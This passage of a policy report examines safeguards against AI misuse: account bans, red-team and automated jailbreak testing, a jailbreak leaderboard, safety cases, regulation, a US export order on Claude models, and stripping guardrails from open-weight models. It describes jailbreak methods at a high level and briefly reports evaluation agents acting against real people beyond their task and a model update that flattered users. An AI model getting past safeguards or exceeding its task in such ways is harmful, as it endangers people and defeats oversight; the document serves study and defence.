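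That operation involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, so losing access to one model was a minor setback. A lone fraudster who depends on a single subscription has fewer alternatives, and may lose days of work or his customers after a ban. The published cases are mostly about large or persistent groups, which probably makes bans look less effective than they are.

Companies can make it harder for banned users to switch providers by warning one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. In the example above, if warnings reduced the share of banned users who carry on to 60%, from 80%, bans would prevent 55% of the harm instead of 40%. Sharing could also expose people who split a project between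 providers.

A provider can help another company by sharing a description of a jailbreak or the address of a server that controls malware, without identifying an ordinary customer. Sharing a list of banned people is riskier, because one company's mistake could shut someone out of several services, and a successful appeal to the first company might not reach the others. Companies that receive a name should therefore treat it as a reason to investigate, and decide for themselves whether to ban the person.

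Warnings also reach only the companies that take part. The Chinese operation's staff ran models on their own machines, where no provider could have acted on a warning from OpenAI.

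## How can anyone tell whether the safeguards work?

A provider that records few attacks can't tell from this alone whether its safeguards are working or attackers are getting past them unnoticed. Providers and outside testers therefore attack the system themselves and try to infer from the results what real attackers could do.

### The order of a sound evaluation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps to developers:

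1. State what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must stop and what the developer assumes about those attackers.
2. List the safeguards. Some prevent users from getting harmful help, some keep attackers out altogether, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are strong enough, and have outsiders collect or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks appear after release.
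5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify deployment, and show the reasoning to outside reviewers.

The later steps depend heavily on how precisely the developer first defines what the safeguards should stop. A usage policy may forbid cyberattacks, but testers also need to know whose attacks the safeguards should stop. A filter that stops a bored teenager may hardly slow down a criminal group with money to spend. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Testers are likely to overlook any misuse that isn't listed.

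Developers also need to test their safeguards together. The Frontier Model Forum notes that testing each safeguard separately helps locate a weak one, while testing them together can reveal failures that occur even when each one works correctly. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes tests in which layered protections failed because attackers wrote prompts that targeted each filter in turn.

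Residual risk is the risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place. According to the Forum, its members decide whether this risk is acceptable before they go ahead with a model that has crossed a capability threshold. Some developers have begun to look for structured ways to estimate residual risk from test results.

### What the different tests measure

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
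|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of prompts | How often known attacks succeed, and whether a new version does better than the last | Attacks that nobody has written down yet |
| Automated search | How often a program finds a working attack, and what the search costs | Attacks that depend on human ingenuity |
| Red team | How long skilled people need to get past the safeguards | Attackers with more time or different skills |
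| Bug bounty, which pays outsiders for weaknesses they report | Whether anyone in a large, varied group finds a way through for the reward on offer | Weaknesses that are worth more to a criminal than the reward |

Success rates on fixed prompts are easy to produce but easy to misread, because an attacker can keep trying. In a November update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time, yet an attacker who made 100 would almost certainly succeed at least once. In AISI figures reported in Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, attackers succeeded more than 62,000 times against 22 models, even though only about 3.4% of their 1.8 million attempts worked.

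A developer can also improve its system's score by training it on known attacks, but this doesn't necessarily make new attacks harder to find. For instance, Anthropic's 99% block rate for the Amazon researchers' technique doesn't measure how long someone would need to find another.

A general or universal jailbreak is a method that works on most harmful requests in a subject. Someone planning a complicated attack may need dozens of answers, so one reusable method is much more useful to them than an occasional lucky prompt. Evaluators can compare the hours an expert needs to find such a method with the time an attacker would be willing to spend, which they can't do with a success rate on fixed prompts.

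Expert hours are still a rough measure. They depend on the testers' skill, what the testers know about the safeguards and how hard they try. A single search is also only one observation, and another team might need a third of the time or ten times as long.

AISI's most recent such figure appears in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Indian Express, May 2026). AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The article doesn't report whether the method worked on other requests, so it may be less valuable than a general jailbreak. In another test, a chatbot first refused to help with a biological weapon but complied after a program sent it thousands of prompts. AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Gemini. Its testers are specialists, and most novices would presumably need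 longer unless somebody shared a working method.

### Four models under the same attacks

Results from different tests are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks and its own definition of success. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who work with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, avoided this problem in *AI Security Leaderboard* by testing four leading models in the same way in July. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by experts. The harmful requests covered five areas: cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

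| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The cost figures for the two more robust models come from FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). They are statistical lower bounds because the search never succeeded.

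On Grok and Gemini, the experts mostly exploited weak points that random search had already found, so a developer could have found them before release with an inexpensive automated search. Grok's improvement in biology also did not carry over to other areas. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four areas they produced at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3.

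Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could still have universal jailbreaks despite the zeros. If all 1,000 attacks in a fair random sample fail, as many as 0.3% of possible attacks could still work, at 95% confidence. The 67 techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so about 300,000 combinations might work. Timm and colleagues also left out methods that adjust an attack according to the model's responses. They expect these methods to be powerful, and a determined attacker would have every reason to use them. AISI's quick success against a ChatGPT model is therefore compatible with FAR.AI's failure to break OpenAI's models.

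FAR.AI presents the attacks as a minimum standard. All of them use accessible techniques, and at least two developers already run defences that withstand them. Failing the test is therefore strong evidence that a developer could do better, but passing is much weaker evidence that a model is secure. The results can also become outdated quickly. Google has since released Gemini 4 Argon, which the July test did not include.

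### A safety case for safeguards

None of these tests directly measures how much harm would still occur. Connecting test results to harm requires a longer argument, which engineers call a safety case. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds for misuse. A developer can argue that its model is incapable of helping with serious harm. If the model is capable, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk low enough.

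Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through an argument about safeguards for an imaginary developer. AISI, where several of them work, explains in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that the aim is to replace a patchwork of evidence with an argument that can support a decision about deployment. To show that its assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, the imaginary developer has to defend the following premises.

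**The threat is limited.** The assistant can raise the risk above the limit only by helping novices follow one known route to large-scale harm. Novices are defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer supports this premise with capability tests and expert judgement. The argument doesn't cover states or skilled groups, so a developer whose model could help them would need a separate argument.

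**The red team fairly measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards.** Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and testers try to get them answered. A curve for each tester shows how many requests they got answered after a given number of hours, with partial credit for partial answers. The testers should be more skilled than the average novice and have at least the same resources. They should also be paid more when they succeed and own no shares in the developer, since a shareholder might want the launch to go ahead.

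**The developer counts the delay from bans.** Constant bans would interrupt the testers' search for jailbreaks, so in the main test the developer only tells them when they would have been banned and adds the delay to their time. To measure this delay, a separate team times how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that an attacker might use but a tester can't.

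**The model of attackers is cautious.** Experts estimate how many people a year will make a serious attempt, how long they will persist, how their chance of success grows with time, and how much damage a success would do. These estimates fill in the expected-harm formula. Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time:

**p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)**

Here *r* is the number of requests the attacker gets answered, *Q* is how many they would make per week with an unguarded assistant, and *E*(*r*) is the time they spend evading safeguards to get *r* answers. The functions *p_pre* and *p_post* give the chance of success with the unguarded and the guarded assistant. Under this equation, an attacker who gets the same answers from the guarded assistant has the same chance of success, but takes longer to get them, and many attackers will have given up by then.

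The developer averages this chance over how long attackers persist, multiplies it by the number of attempts and the damage per success, and subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant. (The paper's printed equation for the risk without an assistant uses the success curve for the unguarded one, which appears to be a misprint.)

**The developer keeps checking and reacts in time.** Testers continue to look for jailbreaks after release, including on social media and black markets. If the estimated risk approaches the limit, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month. Clymer and colleagues chose this deadline arbitrarily, and the right deadline depends on how quickly an attacker could cause harm.

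A developer may not need the full calculation when the test results are extreme. If evading the safeguards clearly takes an attacker more time than the assistant's help would save, the attacker gains nothing from using it.

### A small example

Suppose that 100 novices a year attempt a certain attack, each working on it full time for ten weeks, and that each success does $100 million of damage. Each week of work adds 0.02 percentage points to a novice's chance of success without the assistant, and 0.1 points with an assistant that has no safeguards. The developer will accept at most $30 million of added expected damage a year.

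Without safeguards, an attacker gets ten useful answers from the assistant in 40 hours of work. The red team finds that evading the safeguards takes 4 hours per answer, which adds 40 hours. The ban test shows that an attacker loses an account after every 20 answers and needs 40 hours to replace it, which adds another 20 hours on average for ten answers. The same work now takes 100 hours, so an attacker gets as much done in ten weeks with the safeguards as in four weeks without them.

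| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Successes a year | Added expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.2% | 0.2 | None |
| Unguarded assistant | 1.0% | 1.0 | $80 million |
| Guarded assistant | 0.4% | 0.4 | $20 million |

The safeguards remove three-quarters of the added risk, and the assistant stays within the limit. If the safeguards slowed attackers more than fivefold, novices would do better without the assistant, and the added risk would fall to zero.

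### Where the argument is weakest

The result depends on the measured effort. If attackers needed only 2 hours per answer instead of 4, the added damage would reach the $30 million limit. Two red teams' measurements could plausibly differ by that much, so a cautious developer should want a much wider margin.

The example also assumes that every answer takes the same effort to get. But once somebody publishes a general jailbreak, other attackers can use it with almost no effort. The added damage would then rise to an annual rate of about $47 million if the bans still worked, or the full $80 million if the jailbreak also avoided them.

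A fast response limits this damage. If the developer closed the gap within a month, even a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard would add only about $5 million to that year's total of $20 million. In a simulation with example values, Clymer and colleagues found that the risk passed the limit about three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response would be fast enough.

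This argument only works for attacks that take a long time. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice needs at least two weeks to succeed, and acknowledge that the argument is difficult to make when a few requests can cause serious harm. A theft of login credentials can be over within hours, and a sexualised image of a real person may take a single request. Safeguards against such misuse have to work the first time, because a promise to fix them within a month offers little protection.

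The number of attempts is probably the most doubtful input. Clymer and colleagues hold it fixed, but AI can also raise it. If the assistant led another 100 novices a year to try, with the same chance of success, there would be 0.8 successes a year, compared with 0.2 without it. The added damage would be $60 million, twice the limit, even though the safeguards worked just as well.

Nobody can measure most of these inputs directly, and Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. But in the example, the safeguards remove three-quarters of the added risk whether there are 10 attempts a year or 1,000, and however much damage each success does, provided that the safeguards don't change the number of attempts or the damage. A developer could therefore use the method with some confidence to choose between two sets of safeguards, but should be much less confident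 about claiming that the remaining risk is below a particular figure.

### Ratings of the companies' promises

A safety case needs a limit on acceptable risk, and companies have been reluctant to set one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure.

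Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54%. The scores are low partly because the frameworks were compared with those of industries that have had decades to develop their methods. But that doesn't explain the gap between 18% and 54%, because at least one AI company had already made each of the stronger commitments.

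Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies left important steps, like pausing development, to be decided later, using phrases such as "may consider". Several measured their risk relative to competitors. If every company did this, standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

These scores rate documents, so they may not reflect how well a company guards its models. Stelling and colleagues checked mainly whether commitments were present, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. Some of the frameworks, including Anthropic's, have since changed. The *Second key update*, in which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarises the international report's findings, says that companies' implementation of their frameworks can be mixed and that outsiders find the commitments difficult to verify.

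GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026), by Isabella Duan and colleagues, reviews safeguards against attacks by non-state groups using weapons of mass destruction or cyber tools. It sorts current practice into five types: filtering the training data, further training after the initial training, monitoring, access control, and evaluation before deployment. Evaluation counts as a safeguard because its results can change the conditions of a release and the design of the other safeguards.

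The evidence for some of these practices is limited, even by the industry's own account. The Frontier Model Forum says that researchers still need to establish which harmful outputs data filtering can prevent by itself, and that it is uncertain how well methods for removing specific knowledge from a finished model work. These admissions are fairly credible because companies have little reason to understate how effective their safeguards are.

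### Who does the checking

Most published figures on particular safeguards come from the companies that built them. For example, Google measured the error rates of its Gemini probes, and Anthropic measured how often its classifiers refuse real traffic. Developers know their systems best and can test components that outsiders can't reach. But they choose which results to publish, and a bad result can delay a launch. Internal checks on these decisions often seem weak. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies a score of zero for involving internal auditors.

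Outside tests avoid some of these conflicts of interest, but few exist. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said at the leaderboard's launch that there was "remarkably little independent, systematic evidence" of how safeguards perform against realistic misuse. AISI has more access than most testers. It was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's first Mythos model for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the model's announcement. It also tells companies about the weaknesses it finds so that they can fix them, which means a published result may describe safeguards that have already changed.

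AISI does not certify AI systems as safe. techUK (2024), a trade association, explained early on that the institute would not label systems safe or unsafe, would publish only selected results, and would keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. Safety problems can also interrupt its testing. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access and introduced real-time monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume.

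Developers could make their claims about safeguards easier to check without helping attackers. A high block rate alone leaves out most of what readers need to judge those claims. For each major release, developers could also publish how many skilled people tested the safeguards, for how long, what the testers earned for each success and how many general jailbreaks they found. They could also say which safeguards were switched on and whether testers risked losing their accounts. AISI already recommends publishing the full justification for a deployment, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

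## What do governments require of providers and users?

Companies decide for themselves whether to adopt most of the safeguards described so far. Governments have begun to add four kinds of rule: requirements that developers assess and reduce the risk of misuse, requirements that they report incidents, bans on particular uses, and rules that let the state decide who may have access to a model. The table shows the main examples as they stood in early December 2026.

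| Rule | What it requires | Who must comply | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | Developers that offer such models in the EU | August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery | Keep systems that make such images off the market unless they have adequate safeguards; don't use any system for this purpose | Providers and professional users | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
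| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | Developers of very large models; the main duties need revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar duties, with faster reports | The largest developers | January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| China, measures on generative AI | Stop illegal content; act against users who break the law | Providers that serve the public in mainland China | August 2023 | Fines under other laws; suspension of the service |
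| US guidance, NIST AI 800-1 | Seven objectives for managing misuse | Nobody | Still a draft when last listed | None |
| US export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Bar all foreign nationals | Anthropic | 12 to 30 June 2026 | Penalties under export law |

### Duties to assess and reduce risk

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find and protect the models against theft. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, so fines have been possible for only four months.

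A Code of Practice explains how a company can meet these duties. Under its safety chapter, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and before release it sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision. The report must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it complies with the Act. The developer sets the limit, as with the companies' own thresholds, but here a regulator can demand the evidence and impose a fine.

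California's SB 53 is narrower. It concerns catastrophic risks, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law counts a model's help with weapons of mass destruction, but it counts a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A campaign like GTG-20006's, in which a person chose the targets and refined the agents' instructions, might therefore fall outside the law however much damage it did. SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the state's attorney general can challenge exaggerated claims about safeguards, which are hard for outsiders to check.

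A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million per violation in California. A company of that size could treat the Californian fine as a minor expense, so California's law probably works more through publicity and the threat of fines for repeated violations.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, is the American document that deals most directly with misuse, but it is not binding. It sets seven objectives: identify the risk, plan for it, protect the model from unauthorised access, measure the risk, reduce it before deployment, monitor and respond to misuse, and disclose what has been done. NIST counts only the risk that a model adds to what attackers can already do. The draft also gives roles to cloud companies, app stores and sites that host models. For example,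 a hosting site can write terms against misuse and monitor for violations.

NIST acknowledges that following all of its draft guidance can't guarantee that nobody will misuse a model, and that controls on physical materials may matter much more. The draft drew part of its authority from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, days after the draft appeared. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records that comments closed that March, and it still listed the guidance as in consultation at the end of 2025.

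The White House has since preferred agreements with companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press called it a promise to "self-police". An auditor could check whether safeguards against misuse work as a company claims, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

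### Duties to report incidents

The laws require only serious incidents to be reported, but set short deadlines for doing so. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. Deadlines in the EU's Code range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to ten days for a death.

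Most of the misuse in the companies' threat reports would not meet California's definition of a critical incident, which requires a catastrophe, deaths or injuries, or certain kinds of deception by the model itself. When the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate stole data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company, nobody was physically hurt and the damage probably fell far short of $1 billion. The EU definition is broader and includes serious harm to property, but it wouldn't cover a typical romance scam either. Governments therefore still depend on voluntary publications for most of what they know about misuse. A law could instead require companies to regularly report total numbers of bans, victims warned and attacks of each type, which would reveal trends without a separate report on every case.

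China sets a much lower threshold for reporting. Under its measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers a user doing something illegal must warn the user or restrict or end the service, and must also keep records and notify the authorities. This would cover ordinary fraud, but the measures also forbid content that incites subversion of state power, so a provider may have to report political speech too. Whether a duty to report all illegal use is acceptable therefore depends on what the law makes illegal.

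### The European ban on intimate images

After the outcry over Grok's images, the EU decided to ban systems that produce sexual deepfakes. The ban is part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act. The ban covers child sexual abuse material, as well as realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent.

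A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system intended to make such material. It also breaks the ban if its system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material without significant technical changes. Under the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The preamble lists refusal training, filters and abuse detection as examples. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. One successful jailbreak doesn't by itself make a system illegal, but the system could become illegal if the provider ignores reports of the jailbreak.

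The preamble also protects authorised testing for child sexual abuse material where national law allows it. Without this protection, testers who try to make a model produce such images could be committing a crime.

The ban would still allow some of the images that prompted it. It doesn't cover realistic images in which the person's intimate parts remain hidden, although other laws might. Grok's pictures included one of the Swedish deputy prime minister in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays reporting by Politico. The women's rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz, cited by ComplexDiscovery, also objects that requiring an identifiable person makes protection harder to obtain.

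On the ban's first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the national regulators that the AI Act requires, and eleven other countries had only temporary ones. One day's figures are too little to judge whether the ban will work, but countries without regulators will struggle to enforce it.

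The maximum fine may also be less of a threat to many of these sites than it sounds. Fines for small and medium-sized companies are capped at the lower of the two limits, so an undressing app with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, and its anonymous owner might not pay.

Pressure on the companies that help users find such apps could be more effective. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission immediately used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep undressing apps off their services. The Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines for applying the ban, so providers don't yet have its final view of which safeguards are adequate.

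### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Governments usually start controlling access before a model reaches the public. In China, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The United States has no general licence for AI models, but in June 2026 it used export law to restrict two models that were already in use.

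On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a letter received from the Commerce Department on 12 June ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals immediately, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

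The letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about the Amazon researchers' technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another account of the government's reasons, a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy the model through distillation. The report had a single source, and Anthropic said nobody in government had raised the issue. Hoefer adds that a security researcher who saw the Amazon work considered it defensive research and rejected the word "jailbreak". The government hasn't published its letter, so outsiders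 can't tell which concern mattered most.

The uncertainty matters because the order fits one explanation much better than the other. Foreign nationals are a plausible group to exclude if the danger is a foreign state copying the model. But a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, who would have kept full access under the order if Anthropic had been able to check nationality.

Anthropic complied but disputed the decision. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop every new release. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent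 process set out in law and based on technical facts.

The company had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but its case was still fairly strong, because some of the weaker models that could identify the same vulnerabilities in its tests came from other companies. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

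The government and Anthropic settled the matter by negotiation. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers regained access on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier against the technique. It also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, promptly report significant jailbreaks to it, provide computing power for joint research and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

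Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". Anthropic and the government had already clashed that year over military use of Claude, and in March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk (The Indian Express, *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*). Anthropic called the June order a misunderstanding and did not link it to the earlier dispute. But when a government gives no written reasons, such a link is hard to rule out.

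The US government restricted Anthropic's models and also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. According to a digest on Mondaq, a legal news site, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks warned that slower releases would help China, while other Trump allies thought the caution was justified. Investors complained that nobody knew what rules would apply to the next release.

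### Is access to a model an export?

The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Export law has long covered software and technical data as well as physical goods. It also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, called a deemed export.

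These export rules make most sense when someone hands over an identifiable item, such as a file. Hoefer asks what counts as the export when a model is hosted: the weights, the computation behind an answer or the capability itself. The same model can produce instructions for repairing a login page and a plan to attack a power station. Only the plan would worry a security official, but an order that covers the whole model stops both.

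Business use makes such an order even harder to follow. Suppose a Texas company connects Fable 5 to the software its engineers use, and one engineer is Canadian. Anthropic sees only the company's API key, so to comply without cutting everyone off, the company would have to block that engineer's requests to the model, including those an automated agent sends for her. The National Law Review warned businesses to look for such indirect connections.

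Recording every user's citizenship could prepare providers for future orders, but it would create the same privacy problem that vetting does, on a far larger scale, and citizenship is a poor guide to who intends harm. The order also cut off foreign organisations that use these models to repair software, even though Americans often rely on the same software.

One advantage of export controls for a government is speed. The state could stop access within hours because the models ran on company servers, whereas a new law takes months or years. Hoefer worries that a series of such orders can turn into a set of rules without public consultation. An emergency power would be easier to defend if the government had to give written reasons, show the company its evidence and let an independent body review the order within days. The order could then expire unless that body renewed it.

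Officials also need a way to tell a serious jailbreak from a minor one. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners began drafting a common scale in June. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first criterion, added ability. The scale would make decisions more consistent, but companies shouldn't be the only ones to apply it, because a low score would let them keep selling the model.

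### Holding the user responsible

Criminal law applies to users whichever model they use, even if they switch providers or run one at home. Someone who breaks into a network with an AI agent commits the same offence as someone who does it by hand. The law also doesn't restrict legitimate users, since it doesn't require anyone to filter their requests.

But prosecutors must first identify and catch the attacker, usually after the harm has happened. The Yemeni missile cell and Russian state hackers have little to fear from a European or American court. The threat may be weak even for an ordinary fraudster. Suppose the chance of conviction is 1% and the sentence is five years. The expected punishment is then about 18 days in prison. If a provider's records raised that chance to 10%, the expected punishment would be about six months. In this way, duties on providers can make criminal law more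 effective.

Criminal law also fills part of a gap in the EU's ban on intimate images. The AI Act's rules for users exclude personal, non-professional activity, so they don't apply to a teenager at home who uses AI to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph. A separate EU directive requires member states to criminalize, by June 2027, sharing such fakes publicly when this is likely to cause serious harm. Someone who makes an image and keeps it private may escape both rules, unless national law goes further. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 likewise punishes publication, with up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult.

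Prison sentences and fines paid to the state don't compensate victims. Victims can sue the attacker, who may have no money or be impossible to find, or they can sue the provider. SB 53 doesn't help them sue the provider, because only California's attorney general can seek its penalties. The Commission says that under the EU's image ban, people can complain to a regulator or go directly to court.

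Ordinary liability law can cover harms too small for SB 53, and the families' lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge could test how far it applies to chatbots. But a claimant usually has to prove that the provider's failure caused the harm. A provider can reply that the attacker would have done the same with a search engine or another company's model, and the evidence on how much AI models help attackers is often too weak to disprove this.

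## What can be done about models that anyone can download?

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI. Because the weights are public, an export order like the one against Claude Fable 5 could not recall the model. The commentary points out that most policy debate still assumes a company can withdraw its model.

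### What survives publication

| Safeguard of a hosted model | What happens once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Users can switch them off on their own copies |
| Monitoring and bans | The developer sees no requests and has no account to close |
| Updates | A safer version reaches only the people who choose to install it |
| Recall | The developer can stop offering the files but can't delete existing copies |
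| Labels that mark output as AI-made | Users can remove them |
| Refusal training | It works until somebody removes it |
| Gaps in dangerous knowledge | They last until somebody trains the model on the missing material or supplies it in a document |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses two OpenAI models to illustrate that developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

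Modified open-weight image models are already the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues.

The largest language models are harder to misuse privately because they need expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. But in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for people who couldn't have removed them themselves. Someone could also run the modified model as a paid service in a country that tolerates it.

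### The Financial Times test

In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested how easily people can remove the safeguards from open models. Financial Times journalists removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to the newspaper's report, which the Irish Times carried as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered models, including a version of Google's Gemma 3, responded to requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

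The developer of the software the journalists used claims that people have made more than 3,500 altered models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. He also says he removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that this is a known problem for all open models and that it tests its own models before launch. Meta declined to comment.

The test measured whether the models would answer, and the report doesn't establish that the answers were correct or more useful than a web search. The download figure is the author's own, and some of those users probably just wanted a model that refuses less. Still, *Guardrails Under Test* reports similar results from a pilot study. Two models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. The full sample of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, refused 57% of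 requests outright. Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, ranked among the safest along with Claude, so open models can have good safeguards when they are released.

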